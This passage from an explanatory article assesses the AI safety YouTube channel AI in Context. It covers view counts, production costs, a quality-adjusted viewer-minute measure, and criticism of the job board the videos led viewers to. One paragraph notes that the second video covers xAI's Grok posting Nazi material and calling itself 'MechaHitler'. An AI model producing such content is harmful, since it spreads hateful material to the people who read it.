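The team returned to the argument in its third video, about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* on 10 March that they felt they had been "circling around the central message" before this video, and that they wanted it to go through at least one complete argument for worrying about losing control of AI. They interviewed people with a range of views on the book and explained where they disagreed with it, which partly answers the complaint about expert opinion. By then the first two videos had brought in about 250,000 subscribers, so the team no longer had to win over strangers.

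### Far more viewers than expected

The team had expected the first video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It got nearly two million in its first week. These are the figures Messinger gave on 24 December 2025 for the first two videos:

| | *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2025 | 9 July | 2 October |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
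| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Total cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The first video alone produced more than twice as many engagement hours as everything 80,000 Hours made in 2024.

Part of this success came from the topic. A BBC World Service video about AI 2027 also did unusually well, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna did about eight times as well as her average. 80,000 Hours promoted its video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers, but its existing readers don't account for most of the result. Many of the first viewers came from the newsletter, and the share of people who clicked on the video rose as YouTube showed it more widely, which suggests that it appealed more to strangers than to those first viewers.

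The second video was a better test of the team. It is about how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting Nazi material and calling itself "MechaHitler". Messinger had warned in September that one hit was a poor basis for predicting the next, and the second video got less than a third as many views as the first. But its 2.7 million views were still far more than the team had hoped the first would get. Messinger reasonably concluded that the success of the AI 2027 video hadn't been a one-off.

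Viewers also responded much more to the AI 2027 video than to the advertised explainers of 2024. The AI explainer got about one like for every 2,200 views, while the AI 2027 video got one for every 25. The average viewer still left after about ten of its 34 minutes. Messinger thought this might not be very good, but a commenter pointed out that ten minutes is a long time to hold someone's attention on YouTube.

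View counts kept growing in 2026, though more slowly. By May, 80,000 Hours reported more than 10 million views for the first video, more than 3 million for the second and at least a million for the third, which had been out for about two months.

The second video also won a 2026 Webby, an award for work on the internet. Webby Awards' *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* (2026) lists it as the People's Voice winner for best documentary storytelling. Marketing Brew's *The advertising, media, and PR award winners from the 30th annual Webby* (2026) explains that the public chooses People's Voice winners in an online vote, while a jury chooses the main Webby winners. The award is therefore better evidence of viewers' enthusiasm than of specialists' opinions.

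### What an hour of viewing cost

The first video cost $0.11 per hour of viewing, including production, compared with the $0.40 per hour that 80,000 Hours paid for viewing through ads in 2024. The low cost depended almost entirely on the size of the audience. Views averaged about nine and a half minutes, so 15,000 to 50,000 views would have produced about 2,400 to 7,900 hours. With the same $160,000 budget, each hour would have cost roughly $20 to $68, according to a rough calculation based on Messinger's figures (the calculation is not hers).

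For comparison, 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024 and recorded about 579,000 engagement hours, or about $18 an hour. That spending also paid for services such as one-on-one advice, which don't add to those hours. If the video had drawn the audience the team expected, it would have been an expensive way to get people's attention, so it made more sense as an experiment.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, used a lower total of $126,000, which came from Floyd. Floyd and Messinger both put direct costs at about $50,000, but Floyd estimated staff time at about $75,000 and Messinger at about $110,000. The lower total works out at $0.09 an hour, so it makes little difference which one is right. Both totals seem to cover only the work on that video, excluding the cost of hiring the team and of its earlier experiments.

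A much bigger uncertainty is how much good an hour of viewing does. Messinger thought video viewers were less likely than the website's readers to belong to the target audience and probably less engaged, but also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours in some other way. She estimated that an hour of watching was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading on the website.

At 1/3, the first video cost about $0.34 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. At 1/300, it cost about $34. Messinger wrote that even this would be at the lower end of what 80,000 Hours accepts for other programmes, but she didn't give their figures. An extra hour of reading seems to have cost about $40 in ads in 2024, so on the most pessimistic estimate the first video was about as cost-effective as advertising an article. The second video would have been clearly worse, at about $120. On the optimistic estimate,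 both videos cost far less than the ads for the same amount of reading.

Abramovitch and Chen tried to build the value of the viewing into their measure, which they called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. It starts with the minutes people actually watched and multiplies them by three scores:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

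The audience score is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population, and higher for someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career. The fidelity score measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber. A video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of a Miles video. The alignment score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator most wants people to hear.

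Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying to promote existing videos on YouTube would buy about eight ordinary minutes per dollar. AI in Context did well despite spending the most per video, though Chen had thought cheap videos might do best. Counting minutes favours long videos, but that doesn't fully explain the channel's result. When a commenter, Michael Dickens, counted views per dollar instead, it ranked second of ten, behind a series of TikTok clips.

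People can disagree widely about the scores. Michaël Trazzi, who made the TikTok clips, thought his own YouTube channel deserved a combined score of 2.7, but Abramovitch and Chen had given it 0.2.

### From watching to acting

Another commenter, Lucia, objected that the measure mostly captured consumption, since someone can watch an entire video and then do nothing. Lucia suggested also tracking whether viewers clicked through to career advice, shared the video or reported a change when surveyed. Abramovitch agreed that he really wanted the videos to lead to thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments. He defended minutes watched as an imperfect stand-in, because people rarely act on something they watched for a few seconds.

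Career changes are much harder to count than some other actions a video can prompt. In May 2025, for example, another channel, Siliconversations, released a video urging people to email their political representatives about AI risk. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views.

AI in Context was less definite about what it wanted viewers to do. After the first video, one viewer felt dread and a sense that nothing could be done, and asked for practical steps in later videos. In December, Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what. For the third video, the team tried harder to make next steps clear and built a new page for viewers who wanted more background, skills or opportunities.

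Of the next steps the first video led viewers to, getting a job drew the most criticism. A commenter called Geoffrey asked why 80,000 Hours still advertised jobs at companies that, in Geoffrey's view, were putting humanity at risk of extinction. An academic who had written a report with OpenAI researchers followed the links from the video to the careers pages and then to the job board. Three of the top five jobs there were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The article on whether to work at such companies was much harder to find.

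The academic accepted that people could do good inside these companies, but thought it took skill and some experience. Safety staff had sometimes helped companies ship products, and many who had joined OpenAI out of concern about safety had since left. The academic suggested labelling such jobs as high-risk, or leading people to them through the article. At the very least, 80,000 Hours could have kept these jobs off the top of the board in the week it released the video.

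Conor Barnes, who manages the board, replied that its policy was not to list jobs advancing AI capabilities at the leading companies. He said the board aimed to list jobs that could make a real difference to safety, and he invited people to report any that were safety jobs in name only. He also said the board wouldn't list a job it considered harmful just because a well-meaning applicant might do less damage in it than someone else.

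This is a fair answer to the charge that 80,000 Hours was recruiting people to build more powerful AI. But Geoffrey's deeper objection was that nobody can reliably align superintelligent AI, so even real safety work gives false reassurance. No job board policy could resolve that dispute, because it is about AI itself.

Barnes's reply is less convincing for people who came to the job board from the video. He thought the board might list a job where the average new employee would make things worse but a user of the board would make things better, because the board's users typically knew the ideas of effective altruism. He couldn't immediately think of an example. But the channel was meant to reach people without that background, so the more it succeeded, the less safely the board could assume its users had it. The academic's suggestions would have helped these newcomers.

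Some later evidence fits this worry, but only loosely. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and found that the board was sending them more lower-quality candidates than in 2024, though their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. 80,000 Hours didn't say where the weaker candidates had come from, and the videos are only one possible source.

The evidence on the channel's other aims is mostly anecdotal. The science YouTuber Hank Green urged his followers to watch the second video twice, a sign that its ideas had gained some standing outside AI safety. Messinger could see no clear effect on the video's view count, though many people said they had subscribed because of Green. Ordinary viewers and people who had worked on other big channels also praised the videos, but often for the production or Floyd's presenting, which doesn't show whether the ideas persuaded them.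 Some of the praise came from people already working on AI risk, whom the channel didn't need to persuade.

Stien, the commenter who works in animal advocacy, asked Messinger what the team was evaluating the videos for. On 5 January 2026, Messinger replied that the team had no final measure yet, "so we don't know how much impact we're having!" She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to have a clearer answer within a quarter or two. The March update from 80,000 Hours gave views for the second video but no measure of its effects. In late October, Messinger published a long personal defence of focusing on AI, which also included no results for the channel. The clearer answer she hoped for doesn't seem to have appeared.
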